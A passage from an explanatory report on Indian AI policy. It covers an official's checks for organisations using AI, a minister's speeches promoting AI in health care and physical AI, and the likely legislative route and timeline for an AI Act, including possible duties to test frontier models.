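The checks Patel recommended are for organisations that use AI. They cover which models an organisation uses and when, whether it keeps them up to date, where the data comes from, and whether it can explain the results. A bank should know these things, but they would reveal little about whether a frontier developer could control its next model, and Patel did not suggest that they would. If the government takes "primary responsibility" to mean checks like these, large suppliers will have little reason to object.

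### Krishnan on health care and robots

Krishnan spent the autumn mostly promoting AI. On 18 October, at a conference on health and assistive technology in Varanasi, he said AI could improve health care and make it more accessible and affordable. His examples were disease screening, diagnosis, surgical planning and remote monitoring of intensive-care patients, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Can Transform Healthcare Access, Affordability And Medical Diagnostics In India* (2026). He wanted universities to teach AI across disciplines, and he pointed startups towards support from the IndiaAI Mission.

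Remote monitoring shows why he finds the productivity case so persuasive. If one specialist in Varanasi can watch 30 beds in six small hospitals, using software that flags patients who are getting worse, people in those hospitals get care they would otherwise have to travel for. The numbers are invented and he gave no measured results, but there is a real shortage of specialists.

In early December, Krishnan told a startup conference that India "must move early" on physical AI, according to IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026). Physical AI acts in the world through robots and other equipment. He thought India had a "distinct advantage" in it and should build its own products instead of contributing to other countries' inventions.

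IANS does not report what the advantage is, and a survey released at the same conference gives some reason to doubt it. Of the Indian deep-tech companies surveyed, 95% had field-tested or sold their technology, but 87% were unfunded or at the earliest stages of funding. Their complaints included delays in testing and certification. More public testing capacity would therefore help both the companies and the people who work next to the robots.

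Physical AI also makes Krishnan's rule of "a human in the loop" harder to follow. A doctor has time to overrule a program that misreads an X-ray, but a factory worker may have half a second to stop a robot arm. In that case, the rule has to mean limits that engineers build in beforehand, such as a cage, a speed cap or an automatic stop.

Neither report quotes him on existential risk. This is weak evidence about his beliefs, since officials generally speak on the subject of the event, such as assistive technology. It is better evidence of his priorities, because in the reported speeches he was specific about clinics, startups and robots but not about frontier safety, although he runs the ministry that was supposed to be writing the paper.

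### From a consultation paper to an Act

After publishing the paper, the ministry would collect comments, probably for at least 30 days, since a 2014 government policy asks ministries to allow that long for draft laws. Officials would then write a bill, consult other ministries and send it to the law ministry for checking. AIGEG could be useful at this stage if it meets. The ministry might publish the draft for a second round of comments before the cabinet approved it.

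Vaishnaw could then introduce the bill in either house of Parliament. A parliamentary committee might examine it, which usually takes months. Both houses would have to pass it, the president would have to sign it, and the government would have to announce when each part took effect. Much of the detail would probably come later, in rules that the ministry would have to draft.

India's record is a poor guide to how long this would take. A government committee published a consultation paper on data protection in November 2017, and Parliament passed the Act in August 2023, after the government withdrew an earlier bill. The main rules followed in November 2025. By contrast, Vaishnaw introduced a bill on online gaming on 20 August 2025, both houses had passed it by the next day, and the president signed it on 22 August.

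Parliament can therefore act very quickly when the government knows what it wants. If the ministry published its paper in January 2027 and everything went smoothly, a bill might reach Parliament in the session that usually begins in July. Given the delay so far, 2028 seems at least as likely.

The government could move faster by amending the IT Rules again, as it did in February. That might be enough for watermarks and deepfakes, because the rules already cover platforms. But rules can't go beyond the Act that authorises them, and Parliament wrote the IT Act without AI developers in mind. The measures most relevant to existential risk, such as duties to test frontier models or report dangerous behaviour during training, would take the longest because they would almost certainly need a new Act.
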